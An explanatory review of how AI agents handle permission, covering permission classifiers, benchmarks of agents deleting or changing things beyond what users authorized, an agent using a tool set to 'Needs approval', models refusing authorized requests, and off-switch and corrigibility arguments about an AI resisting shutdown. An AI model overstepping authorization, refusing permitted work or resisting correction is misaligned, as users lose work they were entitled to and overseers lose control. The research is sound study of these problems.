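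Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected some by a naming pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user might have meant only the branches on their own machine, and the deletion would have been irreversible. Auto mode is designed to block both actions. This restriction is stricter than implied authority in agency law, which lets an agent take unstated steps that an instruction requires.

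If a user asks an agent to cancel a job but doesn't make clear which one, a question about which job they mean could also settle permission. If the agent asks "Do you mean job 4172?" and the user says yes, the agent may cancel it, because the user had already asked for a cancellation and only needed to identify the job.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told why and instructed to look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and prompts the user. A mistaken block therefore usually leads the agent to try again rather than interrupting the user.

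In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but mistook an earlier remark for consent. For instance, it could take "Clean up the PR", a request to tidy a proposed code change, as permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the code's history. It could also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar action later.

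Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change that was worth its drawbacks. The classifier's faster first stage missed only 6.6% of the overeager actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls if used alone. The miss rates are rough estimates because they are based on only 52 overeager actions. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

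Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, found far higher miss rates in a different test. They gave three coding agents 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and cleaning up branches. Claude Code's permission checker approved 54% of the actions that exceeded the limits in the answer key, Codex's approved 93%, and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

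For 132 of the 143 such actions, however, the limits appeared in neither the user's request nor the tool results. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and only the answer key restricted this to the user's own files. The agent decided for itself whose files to delete, and under Anthropic's principle that choice needed the user's authorization, although it seems harsh to blame a checker for approving an action that broke a rule nobody had stated.

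The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating its limits, such as the owner of the files, and resubmitted the same actions.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Authorized actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" figures come from a repeat of the original test, and they differ because the checkers were inconsistent. In three rounds, Claude Code's checker approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions.

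Stronger checking models did not reliably help. Codex's checker approved 77 of the agent's 84 out-of-scope actions with the usual model and 82 with a stronger one. The number that Claude Code's checker missed fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to give verdicts, which the software treats as a block. Stating the limits worked better and also changed what the agents tried to do. When the three agents ran the 128 tasks again with sentences stating the limits, none proposed an out-of-scope action.

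Yang and colleagues took the added sentences from the answer key, so the results show how well a checker can perform when the grant is complete. Real users would have to think of the limits themselves. An agent could help by proposing a limit before it starts, such as "I'll delete only your own files from the test environment", and asking the user to approve it.

Inferring permission is hardest to defend when the user has chosen to be asked. *How Agents Ask for Permission* reports that the Claude chatbot sometimes used a tool without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". In one case it created an email draft and, when asked why, said it had inferred permission from the prompt. Users could prevent this only by removing Claude's access to the tool. An unwanted draft does little harm, but a user who chooses "Needs approval" has already said that a request alone does not count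 as permission.

### Predicting permission from earlier decisions

An agent could also infer permission from what a user has approved in the past. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. The participants decided whether it could share particular data with particular tools, such as a passport number with a travel booking service. They could answer "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never".

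The researchers then had a language model predict each person's decisions from their other decisions, their background and the choices of people with similar answers. It was right 85.1% of the time. Always predicting yes would have been right 69% of the time, because people had said yes to that share of the requests in this test. Without any of a person's earlier decisions, the model did slightly worse than that, at 66.9%. With their decisions from one to four scenarios, it was right 77.7% of the time.

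The model was 94.4% accurate on the 25.9% of requests where it was most confident. Across all requests, it would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused. It was especially poor with payment details, where it was right only 59.1% of the time and rejected 87.5% of the requests that people had approved. An AI travel agent using these predictions would still have to ask about the user's card most of the time.

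The test used only the "always" and "never" answers, which made up less than half of participants' decisions on average. In the rest, people had said they wanted the assistant to ask again. A model might correctly predict their next answer, but acting on the prediction would ignore that request.

People's past approvals can also be mistakes. Nine in ten participants approved sharing data unnecessary for the task in at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. A program that learns from such decisions may learn to overshare.

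Li and colleagues object that probable answers cannot guarantee that an agent stays within a safety limit. A more accurate model would reduce this problem, but its predictions would still only be hypothetical consent. Someone who chooses "always share" for their calendar and a booking tool has given standing permission for that combination. If the software extends this to their passport number, it is relying on permission they never gave. ConLeash also turns single decisions into broader rules, but the user picks from the options it shows.

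A user could authorize the prediction system to make some decisions, for example about calendar and music data but never about payments. The permission would then come from the user, and the software would only apply it. The user would also need a way to see what they had approved and to withdraw the approval. Wu and colleagues, who describe their model as a proof of concept, similarly recommend that users decide uncertain cases and be able to revoke earlier permissions.

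### Refusing an authorized request

An agent can also fail by refusing to do something it has permission to do. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but information from the surrounding software authorizes it in only one. A model passes if it carries out the authorized request and refuses the other, so it cannot succeed by always agreeing or always refusing.

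In some pairs, the information lists what the user may do, and in others it identifies a document's author. For example, a user asks the agent to complete the action items in a memo, which include sending a client's contact list to a colleague. The agent should send the list if the software identifies the memo's author as a verified colleague, but not if the author is an unverified outsider.

Ten models took the test in April and May 2026. Without the authorization information, they could not distinguish the two halves of a pair, and they passed 5.8% of the pairs. With both the list and the author's identity, they passed 49%. They refused 86% of the unauthorized requests, up from 40%, but completed only 63% of the authorized ones, up from 61%.

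GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6, MiMo v2.5 Pro and GLM 5.1 refused 98–100% of the unauthorized requests but completed only 33–61% of the authorized ones. They would have scored almost perfectly on a test that counted only refusals. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of the authorized requests but refused only 32% of the unauthorized ones.

Siu and colleagues examined 500 failures on authorized requests. In 22% of them, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, without mentioning whether the user had permission to use it. In another 12%, it cited a missing authorization although the software had reported no such problem. Some other failures were partly due to the test's five-turn limit. Excluding those raised the completion rate with full information from 63% to 67%.

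The answer key also assumes that a verified colleague may give the agent a task through a document. Some employers would want the user to confirm such a request first, which would make a refusal reasonable. That objection does not apply to the pairs where the user makes the request directly and the software lists it as permitted.

Software that checks an agent's actions before they take effect can block unauthorized ones, but it doesn't help when the agent declines to do something the user has authorized. Siu and colleagues calculated that blocking every unauthorized call would raise the pass rate only from 49% to 63%, because the models would still decline the same authorized requests. If an agent declined to change the flight after the user had approved the $60, the user would have to persuade it or change the flight themselves.

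## Whether assistance games can treat permission as information

In an assistance game, an agent could use one calculation to decide both which flight to book and whether to ask before spending $60, so designers would not need separate rules for preferences and permission. Assistance games express mathematically the informal view that permission is only another preference, which makes it clearer exactly what that view implies.

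### How the game works

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game between a human and a robot. At each step both players act, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ is what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. Both players know how likely each value of θ was at the start, and each sees what the other does. The robot's goal is always to maximise the human's reward. If it learns that people want coffee in the morning, it should help them get coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

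The robot gets more reward if it knows θ, so it has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach, without the designer adding a rule that rewards questions. In one of the paper's examples, the human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. A human working alone would make two paperclips. The robot would take this as a clear preference for paperclips and make 90 more, for a total of 92 × 0.52 = 47.8 points. If the human makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04 points at first, but a robot that understands the signal will make 50 more of each, for a total of 51 points.

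The signal works only if the robot knows what the human would have done with a stronger preference. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) explains that what a robot learns from an action depends on the human's whole policy, meaning what they would do for each possible θ. Likewise, if a user approves everything, their "yes" gives the agent no information about what they want.

In an assistance game, asking a question is one of the actions the robot can take. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2020 argument by Shah and colleagues that this is an advantage over methods that learn a person's goals separately from acting on them, because a single policy decides when to learn and when to act. For example, an agent planning a weekend away could book the hotel, which the user needs in any case, before asking about the flight.

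Chatbots usually learn from human ratings of their replies. *AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that this discourages clarifying questions, because the model earns its reward for a single highly rated reply. Earlier experiments with assistance games involved about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* trained an assistant for Minecraft building tasks with about 10^400 possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that the same two players play repeatedly.

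### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to a single decision. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The action is worth U to the human, where U is negative if the action is harmful, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values.

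Suppose the human allows the action when U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off. The robot's options then have these expected values:

- acting: E[U]
- switching off: 0
- deferring to the human: E[max(U, 0)]

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average cannot be lower than the average of U or lower than 0. Deferring is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either helpful or harmful. The proof is a version of the rule that free information never has negative value to someone who uses it well.

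Suppose an agent is deciding whether to pay the $60 change fee. Paying is worth 10 points if the user would want it and −20 if not. The last column subtracts 2 points for interrupting the user.

| Probability that the user wants it | Pay without asking | Do nothing | Ask, if asking is free | Ask, if asking costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.5 |

If asking carries no penalty, the agent asks both when the probability p that the user wants the payment is 0.6 and when it is 0.95. With a 2-point penalty for asking, the agent still asks at 0.6 but pays without permission at 0.95. Asking prevents an average loss of 20 × (1 − p) points, which is less than the penalty when p is above 0.9. When p is below 0.2, the agent does nothing. Horvitz's LookOut program used the same kind of thresholds to decide whether to open a calendar. Garber and colleagues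 note that Freedman and Gleave had already shown that the main off-switch results depend on feedback carrying no penalty.

The game therefore treats "May I spend $60?" like "Morning or evening?". The user's approval matters only as evidence that the payment is a good idea, and a confident enough agent stops seeking it. An agent also has no reason to ask a user who approves everything. At 0.95, asking that user would yield 8.5 points minus the penalty for interrupting. Yet that user's "yes" would authorize the payment as fully as anyone else's. If a designer thinks the agent needs that "yes", the reason has to come from outside this calculation or from something the points leave out.

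### When people make mistakes

People sometimes approve harmful actions or reject helpful ones. Suppose the user gives the wrong answer one time in ten. If the agent is 95% sure that paying would help, asking first is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.1 × 20 = 8.45 points, slightly less than the 8.5 for paying immediately. The agent would therefore pay without permission even if there were no penalty for asking.

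Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defend this kind of result with the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, and few people would disagree. But in the calculation, a toddler and an adult differ only in how well they choose, so the adult's ownership of the money has no weight.

The paper also gives a formula for a human who is more likely to err when less is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the robot's best alternative is

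Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, and π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U. C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain about U and the human's decisions follow U closely, and less when it expects its own choice to be worth a lot and the human is likely to overrule it.

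In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. A designer could make the robot defer more by making it less certain than the evidence warrants, but in the simulations this reduced its value to the human, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

In the off-switch game, a robot that asks permission always stops if the human refuses. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives an order from the human at each step and decides whether to follow it. The paper proves that always obeying is optimal only if the human always gives the best order. If the human sometimes errs, a robot can do better by treating each order as evidence and acting on its overall estimate of what the human wants. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders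 that are best for the human.

The proof assumes that the robot knows which features of a choice could matter to the human. When Milli and colleagues removed some of those features from the robot's model in simulations, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

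For example, an agent booking flights might consider only price and departure time. If the user picks an expensive flight at an awkward hour because a friend will be on it, the agent may treat the choice as a mistake and book the cheaper flight. More data about prices and times would not correct the agent's error.

Milli and colleagues propose that a robot obey at first and check whether its model can explain each order. Their recommended method of estimating preferences can explain almost any single order if it has the right features, so frequent failures suggest that a feature is missing and that the robot should keep obeying. After a trial period of ten orders, the robot with this check did better than the original when features were missing and just as well when they were not.

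"Should Robots Be Obedient?" recommends that robots err on the side of obedience for now and eventually decide for themselves when to obey. Letting a robot decide makes sense for choosing a route or correcting a typing error. It is harder to accept for permission, because a user's refusal still stands even if the robot predicts that the user will regret it.

### When the agent knows something the user doesn't

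An agent may have a reason to act without permission even if asking carries no penalty and the user makes no mistakes. Garber and colleagues show this with an example in which a user wants to delete some files. The user's computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The agent's code works on only one version, equally likely to be either, and only the agent knows which. The table shows the value of running the code. Not running it is worth 0.

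| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens to the files) | +5 |

Suppose the agent always asks "Shall I run the code?" without saying whether the code is older or newer. A user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would yield −1 on average. A user with version 2.0 should agree, because it would yield 2. The average over all four cases is 1 point. If the agent instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75 points.

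The agent could tell the user which version the code is for. The user could then approve only the two combinations that work, which would raise the average to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent that can pass on everything it has observed can always defer without lowering the expected result. But in some cases, giving the user more information or allowing only limited communication makes it best for the agent to defer less.

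This result supports disclosing the exact action and its consequences in permission requests, as the Authorization Closure Graph does. Omitting the charge from a request also makes the user's answer less useful to the agent.

### Learning the answer without asking

An agent may be able to learn what the user would say without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their off-switch result assumes the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot has other sources, it may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide. In the flight errand, an agent could search the user's email, become 95% confident that the user would approve the charge, and pay it.

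Such an incentive would matter much more in a system powerful enough to resist its developers. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off. It must not deceive or manipulate its programmers, and it should repair broken safety measures or report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it and any new systems it builds.

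Soares and colleagues argue that a system can be uncertain about its goal without being corrigible. They imagine one that maximises people's "internal satisfaction". It may not know whether opiates or stimulants produce more satisfaction, and it has reason to find out. But if people tried to turn it off to stop it drugging everyone, it would resist, because it is unsure only how to satisfy people, not whether satisfaction is the right goal.

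Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article in an online reference on AI alignment, develops the objection. In its example, an AI system considers three goals equally likely to be the right one and starts pursuing the first. It then sees its programmers reaching for the off switch and concludes that the first goal is wrong. A compromise between the other two goals would score 50 points under either. If the system shuts down instead, people will pursue the right goal themselves and score 60, so shutting down is better than compromising.

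But the system can also avoid being shut down, study people until it knows which goal is right, and then pursue that goal more effectively than they could, scoring perhaps 100 points. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain. Designers could try to make the remaining uncertainty impossible to resolve, but that would remove the system's reason to defer. The system defers only if it believes people's behaviour reflects the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them.

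People would have less need to correct a system that had learned the right goal. Arbital warns that the rule for learning goals may contain a mistake. The system could then gather all the available evidence, still learn the wrong goal, and resist anyone who tried to fix the rule.

Stuart Russell, a co-author of both Hadfield-Menell papers, debated the objection with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that "keep observing" is an action that the system can announce and people can reject, and that the system should let them decide unless it is sure they would allow it. He also objected that the example gives zero probability to what people really want, which a sensible designer would avoid. He added that even if the designer ruled out the true goal but allowed one that was 0.1%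 different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit.

Yudkowsky answered that a system stops learning when more evidence no longer seems worth the effort, which can happen before it is certain. He expects any learning rule people can currently state to end up far from human values. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether a system could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct.

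Russell's reply is stronger if designers can include a wide enough range of possible goals, and nobody has shown how to guarantee that. But even on his account, a system that is certain of the human's decision is indifferent between asking and acting, so any disadvantage to asking would lead it to act. An agent that has learned the right goal and does not resist being turned off could therefore still make a small payment without asking, if it is confident about the answer and counts the interruption as a disadvantage.

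### Giving permission weight of its own

A designer could subtract points whenever the agent acts without permission. At 0.95, a penalty of just over 1 point would make the agent ask about the $60. But if waiting for an answer might lose the last seat home, worth 50 points, the agent would pay without asking, even with a 20-point penalty. Under any fixed penalty, an agent will act without permission when enough is at stake.

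Rewards for following the user's decision can also distort the agent's behaviour. Soares and colleagues prove this for a system that receives one reward for its normal work and another for shutting down when someone presses a button. The system has an incentive to stop people from pressing the button if the shutdown reward is too low, and to get them to press it if the reward is too high. Similarly, an agent rewarded for each "yes" would have a reason to pressure users into agreeing. In a simple case, designers can match the two rewards so that the system has no reason to influence whether the button is pressed, but it then gains nothing from keeping the button working.

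The designer can instead impose a hard constraint that removes unauthorized actions from the agent's options. At a confidence of 0.95, the agent would then ask first and get an average of 7.5 points, compared with 8.5 for paying immediately. The user loses 1 point on average, but the agent's confidence no longer determines whether it may spend the money.

The constraint has to specify which actions need permission, and an agent still pursuing the result may find a route the constraint doesn't cover, such as having another agent make the payment. For this reason, Soares and colleagues would rather build systems with no incentive to evade control than block each means of evasion. A constraint can also leave an agent with no clearly permitted option. Suppose a user withdraws permission after the agent has cancelled the old flight but before it has booked the new one. Booking the new flight and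 leaving the user without one might both exceed what the user authorized.

The designer can also keep every action available but rank permission above the agent's other objectives. The agent then compares actions on permission first and considers other benefits only to break ties, so no benefit from the flight could make up for a lack of permission. This is a lexicographic ordering, like that of a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Nayebi (2025) proved that a framework of this kind can satisfy criteria for corrigibility without requiring the agent to be uncertain about preferences.

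A ranking can help in the half-finished booking, because the agent can choose the smaller departure from what the user authorized. But a strict ranking can also keep an agent from acting. If the agent is 99.9% sure that it has permission, asking again might raise that to 99.95%, and even this gain would take priority over the whole trip. The designer can treat 99.9% as sufficient, but then has to justify that threshold, and whether the agent acts again depends on its confidence.

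Ranked objectives are compatible with assistance games. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of an assistance game by attaching a shutdown instruction to each possible act. With non-Archimedean utilities, no amount of one good can make up for a lack of another. A designer could use them to rank permission above convenience while the agent still learns the user's other preferences.

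Constraints and rankings can also restrain an agent with the wrong goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result depends on the agent already trying to maximise a human's utility, and building such an agent remains a difficult open problem. The paper instead offers a way to convert any goal into one that accepts updates. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Christiano's argument that training could also make a model reliably corrigible, by rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown. The behaviour would still have to carry over to situations unlike those in training.

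*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) proposes replacing individual preferences with standards suited to an AI system's social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. Everyone with a stake in the system would negotiate and agree on these standards. For a travel agent, they might include getting approval before spending a client's money, with exceptions for emergencies.

This approach is most useful when several people are involved. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) analyse a version in which a robot maximises the sum of several people's payoffs. Suppose an upgrade is worth 30 points to an employee and −20 to the employer who would pay for it. The sum is +10, so the robot would buy the upgrade. But if only the employer can authorise the expense, the robot should not buy it just because the employee strongly wants it. Adding payoffs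 also gives people a reason to exaggerate their preferences, a problem that Fickinger and colleagues try to reduce.

Role norms can determine whose permission counts. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) similarly accepts the lessons of assistance games about uncertainty, but argues that "a mandate is not only an inferred preference". Agreeing on the norms is difficult because airlines, employers and travellers may want different standards, and the more powerful parties may get their way. The agent also has to interpret the norms in cases nobody discussed, and may interpret them badly.

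### How defenders of assistance games can reply

Defenders can argue that the example leaves out how much a user might dislike finding out that the agent spent money without asking. Suppose that dislike takes away 5 points. At 0.95, paying without permission is then worth 3.5 points and asking is worth 7.5, so the agent asks. An agent serving someone who hates interruptions might pay instead, and that user may be pleased.

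The reply works if the agent judges each user correctly. But if the agent wrongly believes that a user doesn't mind, that user loses a protection they need. A user who doesn't want to be asked about small charges can give standing permission for them, so the agent doesn't need to guess.

A stronger reply is that designers can use the calculation to choose a rule instead of having the agent repeat it before every payment. Suppose an agent always estimates a 0.95 probability that the user wants the payment, but the true probability is sometimes 0.7. At 0.7, paying without asking yields 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point, and asking first yields 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5. A rule that requires permission therefore loses 1 point when the agent's estimate is right and gains 4 when it is wrong. With these numbers, the rule is worthwhile if the agent is overconfident in more than one case in five.

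The designer would justify the rule of asking permission by what users want, but the agent would follow it even when it was sure of the answer. Permission would then have independent weight in the agent's decisions, even if the designer didn't believe that permission matters for its own sake. Someone who does believe that would keep the rule even if the agent's estimates were always right and users lost a point each time it asked.

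## What models do when instructions leave something out

A designer choosing between a fixed rule and the agent's own judgment needs to know how good that judgment is. Researchers test it by removing something from a task's complete instructions and giving an agent the rest. They then score the agent against the complete instructions, which stand for what the user wanted. If the test allows questions, an agent that notices the gap can ask about it. Otherwise it has to guess or give up.

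### Guessing which object the user meant

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on DevOps, the work of running software as well as writing it. Typical tasks are deleting old branches, rolling back a release and silencing an alert. Its benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behaviour. Each family has 32 versions of the instruction, which makes 2,208 prompts in total. Within a family, the computer environment and the correct action stay the same.

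The instructions have four levels of clarity about the action and four about the target, which ranges from a full name to "the old one". They also place the work on either a contained development system or a shared production system, where a mistake affects other people and nobody can undo it.

These variations match the attributes in a standard model of access control from NIST, the US standards agency. Under that model, software decides whether to allow a request based on who is making it (the subject), what they want to do (the action), what they want to do it to (the object) and the circumstances (the environment). In UnderSpecBench, the subject is always an agent acting for an authorized user, and the instruction can leave the other three unclear. For example, "Delete the old branch" states the action but doesn't specify which branch is the object.

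An access-control system also needs a policy that states which requests to allow. The benchmark mainly tests missing preferences, such as which branch the user wants to delete, and doesn't test whether the user had the right to give the instruction. But an agent that deletes the wrong branch also acts without permission, as in the case of the traveller with two Friday bookings.

Ji and colleagues tested three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4, in five pairings of model and harness. A harness is the software that runs a model's tool calls and returns the results. They switched off confirmations, so each command took effect without approval, but an agent could still end its run with a question.

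According to the paper's abstract, 55.8–67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary, either by touching the wrong object or by doing more than the task required. The introduction specifies that this range covers only runs in which the agent acted. The range for all runs is 27.0–46.3%. Most of the instructions were deliberately vague, so neither range is an estimate of how often agents cross boundaries in ordinary work.

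The next table covers only runs in which the agent acted. The values in each cell are ordered from the clearest wording to the vaguest, except in the last row, where they are ordered from a contained system to a shared one.

| What varied | Correct action and nothing more | Wrong target | Exceeded scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty of the target | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
| Clarity of the action | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
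| Reach of the consequences | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Uncertainty about the target caused the most damage. In the logs, agents inferred a plausible object from the surrounding files and acted on it. At the vaguest level, agents in the five combinations still acted in 36.4% to 81.3% of runs.

How far the consequences could reach made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones. An agent that calculated the value of a question would ask more often when a wrong guess could do more harm, but Claude Haiku in Claude Code asked in 42.0% of runs on contained systems and only 47.1% on shared ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that an uncertain target gives the agent a list of candidates to ask about, whereas danger doesn't present a missing detail to ask for. An agent that sees four branches may therefore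 ask which one to use, but the fact that other people depend on them seldom leads it to ask for permission.

Missing information does not explain every violation. Even when the target was fully named, agents exceeded the scope of the task in 31.4% of the runs in which they acted, for example by using a broader command than necessary. They exceeded the scope in 14.4% to 37.6% of all runs when a task involved changing a single object, such as a file or a ticket, compared with 59.8% for deployment and traffic settings and 77.2% for infrastructure and monitoring, where one setting can affect many services. The benchmark counts only one answer per task as correct, so it may penalise a few reasonable alternatives.

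### When someone is there to answer

Older models rarely asked about missing details, even when a simulated user was ready to reply. In *AMBIG-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 GitHub issues, which describe software bugs and requested changes. This mostly removed code snippets and error messages. A second copy of GPT-4o, acting as the user, answered questions using the full issue. Most of the gaps were missing facts, but some were missing preferences about how the software should behave.

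The six models almost never asked questions unless the instructions encouraged them to. The researchers then gave each model a mix of complete and shortened issues, with three levels of encouragement. The first three columns of figures show how often a model failed to ask about a shortened issue, and the last shows how often it asked about a complete one.

| Model | Missed, told it may ask | Missed, told to check for gaps | Missed, told that asking is critical | Asked needlessly, told that asking is critical |
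|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 42% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 9% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 90% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 83% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 9% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Encouraging the models to ask questions made Llama ask about almost everything and made DeepSeek ask less. Only the two Claude Sonnet models were fairly accurate at telling the shortened issues from the complete ones. Claude Sonnet 4 did best when told that asking is critical, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 when told to check for gaps, although it then asked needless questions on 24% of the complete issues. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so a model that explored for longer before asking would have scored badly.

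More recent models ask more readily, though this depends heavily on the task. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted one or two details from tasks in three existing benchmarks, producing 285 incomplete versions. They gave each agent a tool for asking a simulated user who knew the deleted details. These details included goals, inputs, background knowledge and constraints, so some were facts and others were preferences. Most of the constraints were requirements for the result, such as a threshold or a deadline. Deleting a budget comes closer to removing authorization, because a budget limits what the agent may spend.

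The table shows the share of runs in which each model asked at least one question.

| Model | Tasks using many tools | Simulated office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | Not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

Answers helped most on the tasks that used many tools. Claude Opus 4.5 had solved all of these with complete instructions, partly because the researchers chose tasks it could solve. With details deleted from the instructions, it solved 47% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, and 78% when it could ask questions.

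Not asking was sometimes justified on code repair, because agents in an earlier trial had reliably worked out the missing detail themselves in 35 of the 100 incomplete versions. But GPT-5.2 asked in most runs and raised its success rate from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom asked and stayed at 79%. On the tool tasks, though, a language model that reviewed the questions judged that GPT-5.2 had asked for too much in 38% of the runs where it asked anything.

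Pu and colleagues also tested whether an agent asks fewer questions when its instructions suggest that interruptions would burden the user. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the tool tasks with different notes about the user added to its instructions. When the note described a user sitting with the agent and waiting to answer, the agent asked 266 questions in 300 runs, and the answers raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points. It asked 124 questions and gained 16.7 points when the note described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure.

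The agent kept 65% of the benefit while asking 47% as many questions, so it mostly dropped the less useful ones. It also asked more about details that earlier agents could not do without than about details they could infer. This is roughly how an agent would behave if it weighed the value of a question against the burden on the user. However, the executive would have gotten worse results than the user who was waiting, and might not have known that the agent was holding back questions. The experiment covered one model, and the burden was only a sentence in the prompt.

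### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent cannot always find the gaps by reading the instructions. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 tasks in which most gaps emerge only as the agent explores. Half the tasks require writing SQL database queries and half require changing code. Each has three to five gaps. A task might ask for "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining quick, or two of its requirements might contradict each other. The gaps are missing facts and preferences, and none concerns whether the agent may act.

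Agents could question a simulated colleague, who revealed a detail only if the question was about one of the planted gaps. The table gives the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the details supplied and then when the agent had to ask for them. It also gives the share of gaps that the agent asked about.

| Model | SQL: supplied → had to ask | SQL gaps asked about | Code: supplied → had to ask | Code gaps asked about |
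|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% → 5% | 15% | 72% → 3% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 86% → 17% | 23% | 64% → 2% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% → 34% | 60% | 88% → 7% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% → 38% | 62% | 69% → 12% | 36% |

The fall in success overstates how poor the agents' judgment was. An agent had to resolve every gap to pass, so one with an 80% chance of finding each gap would find all four in a typical task only about 41% of the time. The researchers also chose gaps that agents couldn't fill by guessing, and kept a task only if models without the question tool solved it at most 5% of the time. The share of gaps that agents asked about is the fairer measure, and on code tasks no model asked about even half of them.

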